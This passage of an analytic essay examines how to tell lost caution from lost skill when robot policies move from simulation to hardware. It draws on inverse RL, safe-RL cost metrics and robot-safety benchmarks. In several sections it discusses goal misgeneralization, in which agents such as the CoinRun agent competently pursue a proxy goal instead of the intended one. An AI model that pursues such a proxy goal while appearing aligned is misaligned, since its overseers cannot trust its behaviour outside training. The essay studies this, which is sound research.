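One such assumption, common in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, is that the agent plans perfectly. Under this assumption, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first remains but is harmless. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units differ. The second arises because one environment happens not to distinguish two reward functions. An experimenter who can freely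 choose how actions lead to outcomes can remove all of it with a small number of experiments.

Attitudes to risk are also hard to identify from behaviour alone. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) assume an optimal agent and a known reward, and try to infer only the agent's attitude to risk. Even then, behaviour in one environment can fit two attitudes that share no optimal policy once the rewards or the physics change. Only one attitude would fit if the observer could see every optimal policy for every possible physics and reward. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) also relies on varying the environment. It identifies an agent's risk aversion from a finite list of candidates by finding environments in which they lead to different choices.

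For the robots in the corridor, however, assuming perfect planning wrongly assigns B a fine of 50, and experiments with other speeds or obstacles would keep giving the same figure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from each standard model of planning before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. An observer who doesn't know how clumsy the robot is cannot check whether its behaviour is within those limits.

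Alternatively, the observer could assume that the aims are known, which is more attractive for robots than for people because engineers wrote the cost function. If B's training ended with a fine of 200 and the policy still applies it, B's choice of medium speed shows that it underestimates the risk. But this assumes a large part of what the engineers want to find out, which is whether training gave the policy that aim in a form that survives the move to hardware.

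A third possibility is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have estimated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. Both decision procedures produce the same call, but reading hers would show which one she used if its variables meant what their names suggested. In the corridor, an internal risk estimate of 1% where the true risk was 4% would point to B. A trained neural network has no named variables, so someone would first have to establish which of its internal signals represented risk.

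Robot researchers already rely on assumptions like these. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested robot models on 50 simulated tasks and counted the "intention" as correct if the gripper came close to the right object at any moment. A fine-tuned version of π0 came close to the right object in 84.5% of episodes, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. The paper concludes that such models tend to understand what to do but fail to carry it out.

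That reading is plausible, but how close a gripper gets to an object is also behaviour, and the gripper may approach the right object for the wrong reason. This can easily happen when there are few objects. The π0 figure fell to 38.9% in the tasks that combined distracting objects with instructions requiring common sense.

### Failures of aim and failures of ability

The difference between a careless robot and a clumsy one is close to the earlier distinction between goal misgeneralization, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal, and capability misgeneralization, where its competence breaks down.

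In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. They counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

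In CoinRun, the agent might have been trying to go right or to reach the wall at the end of each level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, which favours "go right". Watching more of the ordinary levels could not have shown this, because both aims lead to the same behaviour there.

The paper also offers a formal test of whether an agent pursuing some goal would be more likely to produce the observed path than a mechanism with no goal. On a small grid, the test assigned a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went to the wrong square, and about 7% to one that got stuck. The candidate goals were all of the form "reach this square", which from the start excluded anything like the degenerate pairs. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful list of goals is hard to define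 in general, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that the system be capable of the intended goal in the test setting. A system counts as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, to do the task well. One agent in the paper had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. It got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down, which was a capability failure. It showed goal misgeneralization when they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, because it followed the partner competently and kept collecting penalties.

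### Caution learned under a cost limit

A robot may learn in simulation to keep its expected cost within a limit d, then exceed d on hardware. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization only if the robot could have stayed within the limit after a little tuning and its actual behaviour serves some other aim well.

Training under a limit can leave the policy's aim ambiguous in the way the definition requires. The aims "stay within the limit" and "apply the final penalty to each unit of cost" can produce the same behaviour in simulation.

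A policy that has learned a fine and one that has learned a limit can behave differently in a harder world. In the earlier invented example, a skilled policy that had learned a fine of 1 would move to a cost of 20 or more on the real frontier, while one that had learned a limit of 10 would stay at a cost of 10. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training but differ sharply elsewhere, training may produce a fully capable agent that pursues the wrong goal.

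However, most policies that go straight from simulation to hardware are probably not competent enough to move along the real frontier, because they would have to detect that it had changed. A race car whose policy reacts only to the current state is more likely to brake where it braked in simulation and hit the obstacle. This behaviour serves no aim well, apart from trivial ones such as "brake at this distance", so it is better classed as a failure of ability. The tuning requirement doesn't change this classification, because even if brief practice on the real floor fixed the problem, it may have taught the car a new braking distance instead of revealing an ability it already had.

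A robot trained in a simulation where every obstacle is orange might learn to avoid only orange things. On hardware, it might then steer round orange cones but drive into grey boxes, even though it can detect them. Calling this "lost caution" is misleading if the policy's weights are unchanged, because the robot never learned to avoid obstacles in general. The simulation had no grey boxes to reveal this.

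The opposite error also occurs. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An observer who saw only the later steps would probably call the agent very cautious, although the shields no longer protected it from anything.

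### When failures mix

Real failures may not divide neatly into failures of aim and failures of ability. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and then judge which to pursue. Judging a target requires knowing whether the agent can reach it, so better judgement reduces both kinds of failure. For example, a robot that overestimates how well it can steer may choose a bad target, such as the gap between two boxes. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes the examples of goal misgeneralization known at the time as sparse and open to interpretation.

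Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed treating a system's reliability in new settings as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended goal, but conceded that there is no obvious way to measure either. In the comments, one reader asked whether any capability failure could equally count as an alignment failure. Another gave the example of robots that plan by search, which often do badly in new settings because the search is too hard. This commenter granted that one could always infer some odd reward function that made the robot's behaviour optimal, but thought this went too far. In practice, people can run experiments as well as observe passively, for example by fine-tuning the system or changing its prompt.

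Fine-tuning and prompting both seem to help, but in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns a fixed policy. Fine-tuning changes the policy, and two networks that behave identically beforehand may respond quite differently to it, so it provides information that even a complete record of the original behaviour would lack. A robot's response to a new prompt is part of its existing policy, so degenerate explanations can still fit it. Prompting helps because it is easier to accept that the words "keep clear of the glass" don't improve a robot's steering than to accept that the robot plans perfectly.

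A prompt that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, argue that a robot's success cannot show whether it followed the instruction or guessed the task from the scene. In their experiments, changing the instructions changed both task performance and the action predictions inside the models, but the instructions appeared to contribute only weakly to the final actions. A robot that ignores a request for care may therefore have registered the request, but with little effect on its motors.

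Another commenter on Mikulik's post, William_S, suggested measuring capability by inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new setting, training a fresh system to do equally well on it, and counting the training steps. But inferring the reward function requires an assumption about how well the system plans. If planning were assumed to be perfect, the method would rate robot B in the corridor as fully competent, with a fine of 50.

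### What an experiment must vary

In the corridor example, raising the reward for speed would affect A and B equally, as would doubling the penalty that each applies, so neither change would tell them apart. Changing how easily the robot can detect the risk would, because with accurate perception B slows down while A continues at medium speed. An experiment therefore has to change the robot's information or ability while leaving its incentives alone.

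Changing the robot's incentives but not its ability tests a different question, whether its safe behaviour depends on the cost of violations at all. A robot that avoids walls only because collisions delay it would behave the same if it were trained without the violation cost.

The rival explanations must also predict different actions in the test situations, as they did for the CoinRun agent at the permeable wall. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the same principle to training, where situations that separate the true goal from its proxy encourage the agent to learn the true one. In a robot test, the physical danger must stay the same too. If engineers fit a thick padded frame to make a glass door easier to see, and the robot then hits it less often, the cause may be the narrower opening or the padding rather than better perception.

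## What separately reported reward and cost can show

Hardware studies usually report something simpler than such experiments, namely the average reward and average cost in simulation and on the real robot. Readers can't use these four numbers to distinguish robots A and B in the corridor, because both earn the same reward at the same cost. They can still use them to rule out some explanations, though how many depends partly on how the engineers counted reward and cost.

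### Adding up cost over an episode

Suppose an engineer runs a robot for N episodes. Episode i lasts T_i steps, and the cost at step t is c_{i,t}. The cumulative cost of the episode is

C_i = c_{i,1} + c_{i,2} + … + c_{i,T_i}

The average of C_i over the N episodes estimates the policy's expected cost, ignoring discounting. The cost limit applies to this average, which can fall when a robot performs worse.

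Suppose a walking robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step in which it bends a joint too far. In simulation, it walks for 1,000 steps and bends a joint too far on 2% of them, so its total cost is 20. On hardware, it does so on 10% of its steps, but it falls over after 150 steps, which ends the episode with a total cost of 15. The total cost is a quarter lower, although the robot bends a joint too far five times as often. Its total reward is also lower, because it stopped walking early. Someone who saw only total reward and total cost might conclude that the robot had given up some performance for safety.

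Dividing by the number of steps corrects this:

cost per step = (C_1 + … + C_N) / (T_1 + … + T_N)

The cost per step is 0.02 in simulation and 0.10 on hardware. But a robot can lower its cost per step by knocking over a vase and then standing still for the rest of the episode. Total cost and cost per step therefore both need to be reported with episode lengths, or at least the number of falls. As and colleagues tested a rival training method called RAMU on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The robot followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the others, so a low total for joint strain would have been little evidence of caution.

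A third measure is the time exposed to risk, X_i, which is the number of steps on which the robot is close enough to a hazard to violate a constraint. The time in a warning zone that Lyu and colleagues record is one version of it. If costs arise only on those steps, then

C_i = X_i × (C_i / X_i)

so a rise in cost can come from longer exposure, from a higher cost per exposed step, or from both. A robot with weak motors might take 80 steps to pass a shelf of glasses that it passed in 40 steps in simulation. If it touches a glass on one step in ten in both cases, its cost doubles from 4 to 8 only because it stays near the shelf for longer. The measure has a drawback, though. A careful robot may take a longer route that avoids the shelf, and the cost per exposed step gives it no credit for doing so.

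Worst-violation severity is the largest violation in an episode:

S_i = the maximum over t of s_{i,t}

where s_{i,t} is the size of the violation at step t, as in the force scores of Fan and colleagues. Ten light touches and one hard crash can have the same total cost and very different severities. The race car's collision cost grows with the square of its speed, so a fourfold rise could mean crashes at twice the speed or four times as many of them. Only a separate count or a severity score would show which.

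### Sorting whole episodes

For each episode, studies of robot arms often record whether the robot completed the task and whether it violated a constraint, instead of a running cost.

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Safe success (SS) | Unsafe success (US) |
| Task not completed | Safe failure (SF) | Unsafe failure (UF) |

If each symbol stands for a share of all episodes, the four add up to 1. The success rate is SS + US and the violation rate is US + UF. An episode with one violation counts the same as an episode with twenty.

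Researchers report unsafe successes either as a share of all episodes (US) or as a share of successes (US / (SS + US)), and the choice can change which robot looks safer. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran VLA models on 200 simulated household tasks for a Franka robot arm, three times each. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of the tasks, π0.5 and SmolVLA each had 12 unsafe successes in 600 episodes, or 2%. But π0.5 completed the task in 191 episodes and SmolVLA in only 57, so unsafe successes made up 6% of π0.5's successes and 21% of SmolVLA's. Someone who finds the task done and wants to know how likely it is that something is broken needs the share of successes. The share of all episodes can fall simply because the robot has become worse at the task.

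### Four patterns after transfer

Comparing reward and cost before and after transfer gives four basic patterns. Reward or cost can also improve, but the difficult cases are mostly among these:

| Reward | Cost | Explanations the pattern allows |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | Little changed, or several changes cancelled out |
| Held | Rose | The robot accepts more risk; it wastes cost through lost skill; or the real world demands more cost for the same reward |
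| Fell | Held | A harder world, lost skill, more caution, or less activity, including early falls |
| Fell | Rose | Lost skill or a harder world, either of which can hide a loss of caution |

The second row looks most like lost caution, because the robot still does its job but less safely. However, reward and cost give only the robot's position on the graph, and we can infer very little from them about the attainable frontier above it.

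Suppose a policy has cost 10 and reward 80 in simulation, and cost 20 and reward 80 on hardware. If another policy could earn 80 at cost 10 on hardware, the extra 10 units of cost are unnecessary and the robot has lost skill. But if the highest achievable reward on hardware rises in a straight line from 60 at cost 10 to 80 at cost 20, no policy could earn 80 at a lower cost. The measurements fit both cases. Even in the second case, the policy may be applying the same penalty per unit of cost as in simulation, since avoiding each unit now means giving up 2 units of reward.

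As and colleagues construct an example in which cost rises and reward doesn't fall, although the robot does exactly what it did in simulation. The robot chooses once between two actions. Either action may lead to a state where the robot earns 1 unit of reward and incurs 1 unit of cost on every later step, and otherwise it gets neither. The example works for any small mismatch, so take one of 10 percentage points:

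| | Chance of reaching that state in simulation | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 60% | 70% |
| Second action | 50% | 60% |

The cost limit corresponds to a 60% chance. Training picks the first action, which earns the most reward and just meets the limit. In reality, the same action breaks the limit and earns more reward than it did in simulation. The policy is still on the real frontier, because reward and cost are always equal in this example, so no policy can earn more at that cost. The robot made the same choice in simulation and in reality, but an observer who saw only the totals might think it had started accepting more cost for more reward.

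The other rows are also inconclusive. When reward falls and cost rises, all three explanations can be true at once, as in the earlier invented example. When both hold steady, the policy may still have lost its caution, because if extra risk no longer increases reward on hardware, the robot gives up no reward by staying safe.

To use the table, engineers must also be able to tell "held" from "rose". After five trials with no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten trials with none, it could still be as high as 26%.

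Testing a second policy on the same machine helps more than measuring the first more precisely. If the second policy earns more reward at lower cost, the first must lie below the real frontier, even if we don't know exactly where that frontier is. The first policy therefore falls short in skill, though it may also have lost caution.

### A bound on the rise in cost

The race car study includes such a comparison, between ordinary domain randomization and a method called SPiDR that As and colleagues designed around a bound on the real cost. In simplified notation, the bound is

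C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D(π)

Here C_sim(π) is the policy's average cost across the randomized simulators, and γ is the discount factor. D(π) is the average distance between the simulated next state and the real one, over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation. If motion is partly random, this distance is the smallest average shift that would make the simulated outcomes match the real ones. L is the maximum rate at which expected future cost on the real robot can change from one state to a neighbouring one.

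The proof replaces real motion with simulated motion one step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected future cost by at most L times the distance between the two outcomes, and summing the discounted changes gives the factor γ / (1 − γ). Small errors can therefore have a large effect. With γ = 0.99, L = 2 per metre and an average error of 1 centimetre, the extra term is 99 × 2 × 0.01, or about 2. A policy with a simulated cost of 4 could then have a real cost of almost 6, and to guarantee a limit of 5, a designer would have to reduce the simulated cost to about 3.

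The bound holds for any fixed policy, careful or reckless, and has no separate terms for caution, skill and difficulty. If zero-shot transfer raises the cost by 2, the mismatch was large enough to allow that rise. This is true whether the car now incurs more cost than its reward requires or has moved along the real reward-cost frontier, so an engineer can't use the bound to tell which happened.

Nobody can calculate L or D exactly without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore uses disagreement among simulators as a stand-in. It takes a state and an action, asks several randomized simulators for the next state, and adds up the variances of their answers to get a number v. Training then uses the cost

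c + λv

where c is the ordinary cost and the weight λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. (This λ is different from the fine in constrained training.) The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, as well as violations. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and using more of them made little difference to reward.

Simulators that all leave out the same thing can agree with each other and still be wrong. The proof that v is large enough assumes that the real motion is close to the average of the randomized simulators. Even so, SPiDR was the only method in the paper to meet the limit in the simulated race car test, where the training simulators left out tyre forces. One possible reason is that the simulators disagreed most during hard driving, when tyre forces also matter. In a separate task where a cart swings up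 a pole, disagreement did grow with the size of the action.

Tangri and Calliess object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and doesn't certify a particular policy on a particular machine. Their method estimates a new policy's real cost before it runs, using recordings of an older policy known to be safe. It gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one. For example, suppose the old policy slows down at a doorway half the time and the new one a quarter of the time. Slow passes then get a weight of 0.5 and fast ones a weight of 1.5. If a slow pass has a cost of 1 and a fast one a cost of 5, the weighted average is (0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 5) / 2 = 4, which is the new policy's average cost.

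The engineers deploy the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on this estimate is within the limit. A poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, although it can increase the amount of real data the test needs. The test seems a better basis than simulated cost for deciding whether to deploy a policy. Like any estimate of cost alone, it doesn't explain why the cost is high or low.

### The race car and the quadruped

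As and colleagues trained both kinds of policy in simulation and ran each one five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. They plot the hardware results without a table of values, so the directions of the differences are clearer than their sizes.

On the car, SPiDR stayed within the limit that ordinary domain randomization broke, and it earned more reward because it avoided overshooting the goal. At each step, the reward is the distance by which the car has moved closer to the goal, plus 1 if it is within 0.3 of the goal, minus small penalties for large or abrupt actions. When the car overshoots, moving away from the goal cancels the reward it gained by approaching, and the car gets the bonus for only a few steps.

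Cost clearly rose for the domain-randomized policies. The reward comparison is between two methods on the real car, so it doesn't by itself show whether this case belongs in the second or fourth row of the pattern table. It does put the domain-randomized policies below the real frontier. I think lost skill is the natural reading, since these policies were trained to earn reward in simulation and nothing suggests that they overshot there. The result doesn't show how much of the extra cost came from lost skill.

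The car result is slightly less impressive as a test of zero-shot transfer because the final balance between reward and safety depended partly on hardware data, even though the policies themselves were not trained on hardware. The recommended procedure starts with a large λ and lowers it after trials on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the limit. According to the paper, a large enough starting value makes the first deployment safe, and the later trials only recover performance. On the car, the team tried values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 met the limit with good reward.

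The Go1 had to follow commands for its forward, sideways and turning speeds. It incurred a cost of 1 on every time step in which any joint was more than three-quarters of the way to one of its limits. This cost was meant to keep the legs from hitting each other, which can damage the robot or make it fall. Joint positions are easy to measure accurately on the real machine, so the cost means much the same there as in simulation. The comparison is slightly less direct for the car, because its collision cost depends on speed, which the team had to estimate from motion-capture data.

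SPiDR and domain randomization lost similar amounts of reward when they moved to the real Go1, but only domain randomization broke the joint limit. SPiDR therefore fits the third row of the table, and domain randomization fits the fourth. The team found the same difference in safety when it repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm.

The similar loss of reward suggests a common cause. The real robot and floor may be harder for any policy, or both methods may share a weakness from their common simulator. A common cause can't explain why only one method broke the limit. If the two also earned about the same reward on hardware, the domain-randomized policies were bending the joints further for no visible benefit, which suggests wasted cost. This is weaker evidence of lost skill than the car result, where the safer policy earned more. On the Go1, the safer policy would only have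 matched the others' reward, and the frontier may be flat between the two costs. In that case the domain-randomized policies earned all the reward available to them, and an engineer who measures skill by reward at a fixed cost would find no shortfall.

The domain-randomized policies kept to the joint-strain limit in simulation. Their extra strain on hardware therefore seems more likely to come from a thin margin that real motion used up than from indifference to the limit, even though they could easily have avoided the strain without losing reward.

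### Robots that look safe because they do little

The third row of the table includes robots that become less active, and inactivity can make even a very poor robot look safe. Peng and colleagues count violations only after a robot has engaged, meaning that some part of its arm has touched a task object. Their tasks include taking a cup from among other tableware, closing a jar before lifting it, and wiping a dirty dish before pouring food into it. Software checks every step against fixed rules, such as keeping the jar on the table until it is closed. A violation doesn't end the episode, so a robot can't shorten the time it is checked by failing early.

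Three models without fine-tuning on these tasks avoided violations in 78–83% of episodes, but they completed the task in fewer than 2% of episodes and often never touched anything. In episodes where they did engage, they violated a constraint 30–54% of the time.

The overall violation rate is the product of two quantities:

violation rate = engagement rate × violation rate among engaged episodes

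Before fine-tuning, π0.5 engaged in 41.3% of episodes and violated a constraint in 54.0% of those, or 22.3% of all episodes. Fine-tuning raised engagement to 83.7% and cut the violation rate among engaged episodes to 20.9%, or 17.5% of all episodes. The robot was now far less likely to cause a violation once it touched something, but the overall rate fell only slightly because it engaged in about twice as many episodes.

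The two changes largely offset each other. If only engagement had changed, the overall rate would have been 0.837 × 0.540, or about 45%. Greater engagement thus added 23 percentage points, and better behaviour once engaged removed 28. If we take the changes in the other order, better behaviour removes 14 points and greater engagement adds 9, with the same net result.

For the other two models, fine-tuning increased the overall violation rate. Their violation rate among engaged episodes fell, but some of that fall is misleading. No model ever violated a constraint on the 55 clutter tasks, in which the robot retrieves an object from among others. Fine-tuned models engaged in these tasks more often, which can lower the average even if a model handles every other task just as badly as before. The published counts make it possible to leave the clutter tasks out:

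| Model, before → after fine-tuning | Engaged | Violations among engaged episodes | The same, without clutter tasks | Violations among all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41% → 84% | 54% → 21% | 61% → 29% | 22% → 18% |
| π0 | 56% → 96% | 30% → 25% | 51% → 35% | 17% → 24% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 61% → 58% | 17% → 37% |

π0.5 still shows an improvement after this check, and π0's improvement is larger than in the original figures. SmolVLA hardly improved, and on some tasks it got worse. When it had to unstack objects without toppling any, its violation rate among engaged episodes rose from 57% to 78%. It is therefore safest to read engagement-conditioned rates separately for each kind of task.

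The timing of the first violation is another clue. Before fine-tuning, half of each model's violations on a typical kind of task came within the first 5% of the time remaining after first contact. After fine-tuning, π0.5 didn't reach the halfway point in its violations until 19% of that time had passed on the drawer tasks and 34% on the unstacking tasks. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign of competence, because the stronger models get through the approach and go wrong later, during manipulation. That seems plausible, but a robot that reaches for things recklessly would also violate constraints at first contact.

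Fine-tuning trained the models to imitate successful, safe demonstrations and used no cost signal. The success rate of π0.5 rose from 2% to 32% while its violations per engaged episode fell, and better skill could explain both changes.

Counting only episodes in which the robot engages also discards some real caution. A robot that declines to reach past a lit candle has not engaged, so its good decision isn't counted. Refusal probably doesn't explain why the models without fine-tuning failed to engage, because π0.5 also left the objects alone in 82% of the clutter episodes, where no model caused a violation. In general, though, telling refusal from inability requires a harmless version of the same task.

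A lower violation rate after conditions change can also reflect inactivity rather than caution. When Peng and colleagues moved the objects on the table, the fine-tuned SmolVLA's overall violation rate fell from 37% to 25%, but its engagement also fell from 89% to 70%, and its success rate from 10% to 6%. Without the clutter tasks, its violation rate among engaged episodes hardly changed, at 54% compared with 58%.

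### The same arm in simulation and on hardware

Peng and colleagues also ran three fine-tuned models (π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6) on a physical Franka arm. The two tasks were retrieving an object from clutter, and clearing the path of a drawer and opening it. Each model attempted each task 30 times in the usual scene and 30 times in a changed scene. The team recoloured the target in half of the changed episodes and moved objects in the other half. They ran the same number of episodes in matching simulated scenes.

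Over all 360 episodes, the models completed the task 131 times in simulation and 134 times on hardware. Violations rose from 46 to 123. Reward held and cost rose, which is the pattern that looks most like lost caution. Splitting the counts by task and scene, with 90 episodes in each row on each side, shows where the rise came from:

| Task and scene | Successes, simulation → hardware | Episodes with a violation, simulation → hardware |
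|---|---|---|
| Clutter, usual scene | 57 → 50 | 0 → 4 |
| Clutter, changed scene | 41 → 49 | 0 → 53 |
| Drawer, usual scene | 23 → 25 | 27 → 29 |
| Drawer, changed scene | 10 → 10 | 19 → 37 |

Almost all the extra violations came in changed scenes. A general loss of caution on hardware, or a real world that was harder throughout, should also have increased violations in the usual scenes, but they rose little there. Trouble recognising or locating things in the changed scenes seems a better guess, since recolouring an object doesn't make it heavier or more slippery. However, the published counts pool recoloured and moved objects, and a moved object can be physically harder to reach.

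The clearest single case is π0.5 in the changed clutter scenes, where the success rate alone would have made the move to hardware look like an improvement. Successes rose from 18 of 30 in simulation to 27 of 30 on hardware, but episodes with violations rose from none to 17, of which 14 were unsafe successes.

Part of the rise in violations may come from how they were counted. In simulation, software applied exact thresholds, such as how far an object may tilt, while a human operator judged the physical episodes. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. An operator stricter than the software could have counted more violations, but it is hard to see why the operator would be stricter mainly in changed scenes.

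Simulation predicted the models' success rates well but their constraint violation rates poorly. Across the 12 combinations of model, task and scene, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for violations. Twelve points is a small sample. Half of the simulated violation rates were zero, but this doesn't explain the weak agreement, because the correlation across the six drawer results alone is about 0.02. Simulation also ranked the three models correctly for safe success in every setting. An engineer could reasonably use these simulated results to choose between models, but not to predict how often the chosen model will violate constraints.

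The physical results also lack a breakdown by engagement, which would help explain GR00T's results on the real drawer task. Its violations fell from 21 of 30 episodes in the usual scene to 4 of 30 in the changed one, while its safe failures rose from 8 to 25. It may have handled the objects more gently, or it may have stopped reaching them.

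## Paired safe and hazardous versions of one task

If GR00T did stop reaching for the drawer, testing it on a harmless task that needs the same movements could help show why. If the robot completes the harmless task but doesn't attempt the dangerous one, inability is a poor explanation for the difference.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of paired safe and hazardous tasks for VLA models. In one pair, the hazardous task is to push a metal utensil into a power socket, and the safe task is to push an object into a harmless slot. In another, the robot places a power bank on a stove or on a tray. The two tasks in a pair share a room, a layout, starting positions and a type of movement. They differ in which object goes where, and in the words the instruction uses for the object and its destination.

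These hazards depend on what an action means in context rather than on how much force the robot uses. Handing a knife to a baby takes the same movement as handing over a toy, so a limit on speed or contact force would allow both or block both. Paired versions are harder to build for collisions, because removing the hazard also makes the task easier. For example, a robot that has to avoid a vase must move differently from one with no vase in its way.

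### Attempt, commit and success

The benchmark records three events in each episode, each counted only if the previous one has happened. The robot attempts the task when its gripper first comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. It commits when the gripper or the carried object reaches a place where harm is imminent, such as the space around the socket or above a pet's bowl. It succeeds when the simulator registers the task as complete, which on a hazardous version means the harm has occurred.

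A robot can carry out almost all of a dangerous procedure and then fumble, so a low success rate on hazardous tasks doesn't show refusal. On the hazardous version of the outlet task, the model NORA committed in 62% of episodes and completed the task in 34%, while the model VLA-Adapter committed in 46% and completed it in 36%. NORA got close to causing harm more often, but its completion rate makes it look slightly safer because it failed more often at the last step.

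An unfinished task can also do harm. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies trained not to perform a particular task. Some never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time they took over from the original policy midway through the task. Others left a bottle-placing task unfinished but dropped the bottle. A policy that refuses a task when tested only from the usual starting position may therefore fail to refuse on a real robot that has slipped or stalled partway through.

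### Hazardous completions rise with skill

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLA models on 1,000 simulated demonstrations, 100 for each of ten safe tasks. No demonstration showed a hazardous task. They then tested each model on ten pairs, with up to 150 safe and 150 hazardous episodes per pair. Averaging their published rates over the ten pairs gives:

| Model | Attempted, safe / hazardous | Committed, safe / hazardous | Succeeded, safe / hazardous |
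|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 54% / 43% | 14% / 13% | 7% / 6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 73% / 70% | 53% / 44% | 25% / 22% |
| NORA | 82% / 69% | 68% / 50% | 28% / 23% |
| π0 | 86% / 80% | 66% / 61% | 36% / 33% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed by far the fewest hazardous tasks, but it rarely completed the safe ones either. Both OpenVLA-OFT and π0 completed hazardous tasks about 90% as often as safe ones, so neither was selective. OpenVLA-OFT completed fewer hazardous tasks because it was less able.

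The individual pairs vary more than the averages. On the outlet task, π0 attempted each twin in 93% of episodes. It completed the safe one in 47% and the hazardous one in 44%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the task was to put an egg in a microwave, π0 attempted the safe twin in 84% of episodes and the hazardous one in 65%. It committed in 35% of safe episodes and 11% of hazardous ones, and succeeded in 18% and 7%.

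The team also compared an early version of each model with the final one. Early in training, π0 never completed either version of a pouring task. By the end, it completed the safe version in 24% of episodes and poured liquid over electronics in 18%. On a task that involved putting an item such as medicine or a battery into a drinking glass, hazardous completions rose from 0% to 34% for π0, from 2% to 27% for NORA, from 1% to 18% for VLA-Adapter and from 0% to 5% for OpenVLA-OFT. Chen and colleagues call this "hazard amplification".

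Results on the safe versions of the tasks suggest that the early π0 looked safe only because it was inactive, like the models that Peng and colleagues tested before fine-tuning. It had little caution for training to remove, and the ability it gained applied to both the safe and hazardous versions.

A second experiment made π0 more cautious with almost no change in skill. The team added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot received a hazardous instruction, moved towards the objects and returned to a resting position before the point of commitment. After this training, π0 committed to hazardous tasks in 6% of episodes instead of 61%, and completed them in 4% instead of 33%. Its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 36%, whereas it would have fallen if the robot had only become clumsier.

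After the robots learned to refuse, failures on the outlet and stove hazards almost disappeared. Most of the remaining failures came in pairs whose safe and hazardous versions look and sound alike, such as handing an object to a baby. The robots may have learned which scenes and phrases went with refusal without learning what makes an action dangerous. If so, a moved camera or different lighting on hardware could weaken the refusal.

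### Sensitivity and criterion

A robot can avoid hazardous tasks by distinguishing them from safe ones or by holding back from every task. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, measures these separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the robot tells the two kinds of task apart, and the criterion (c) is its general readiness to hold back.

A single accuracy figure can hide this difference. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two language models that had to decide whether a request called for using a software tool. Their accuracies, averaged over requests that needed a tool and requests that didn't, were 0.65 and 0.64. The models told the two kinds of request apart about equally well, but one rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while the other used it on most requests, including many that didn't need it.

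The theory assumes that each episode gives the robot some evidence of danger, and that the robot holds back when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve across safe episodes and another, with the same spread but a higher centre, across hazardous ones. d′ is the distance between the two centres, in units of that spread, and c is the distance from their midpoint to the threshold.

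If H is the share of hazardous episodes in which the robot holds back, and F is the share of safe episodes in which it does so, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.16) ≈ −1 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the same formulas to refusals by language models. A lower c means the robot or model is more inclined to hold back. Dong and colleagues count acting, instead of holding back, as the response, so the sign of c is reversed in their work.

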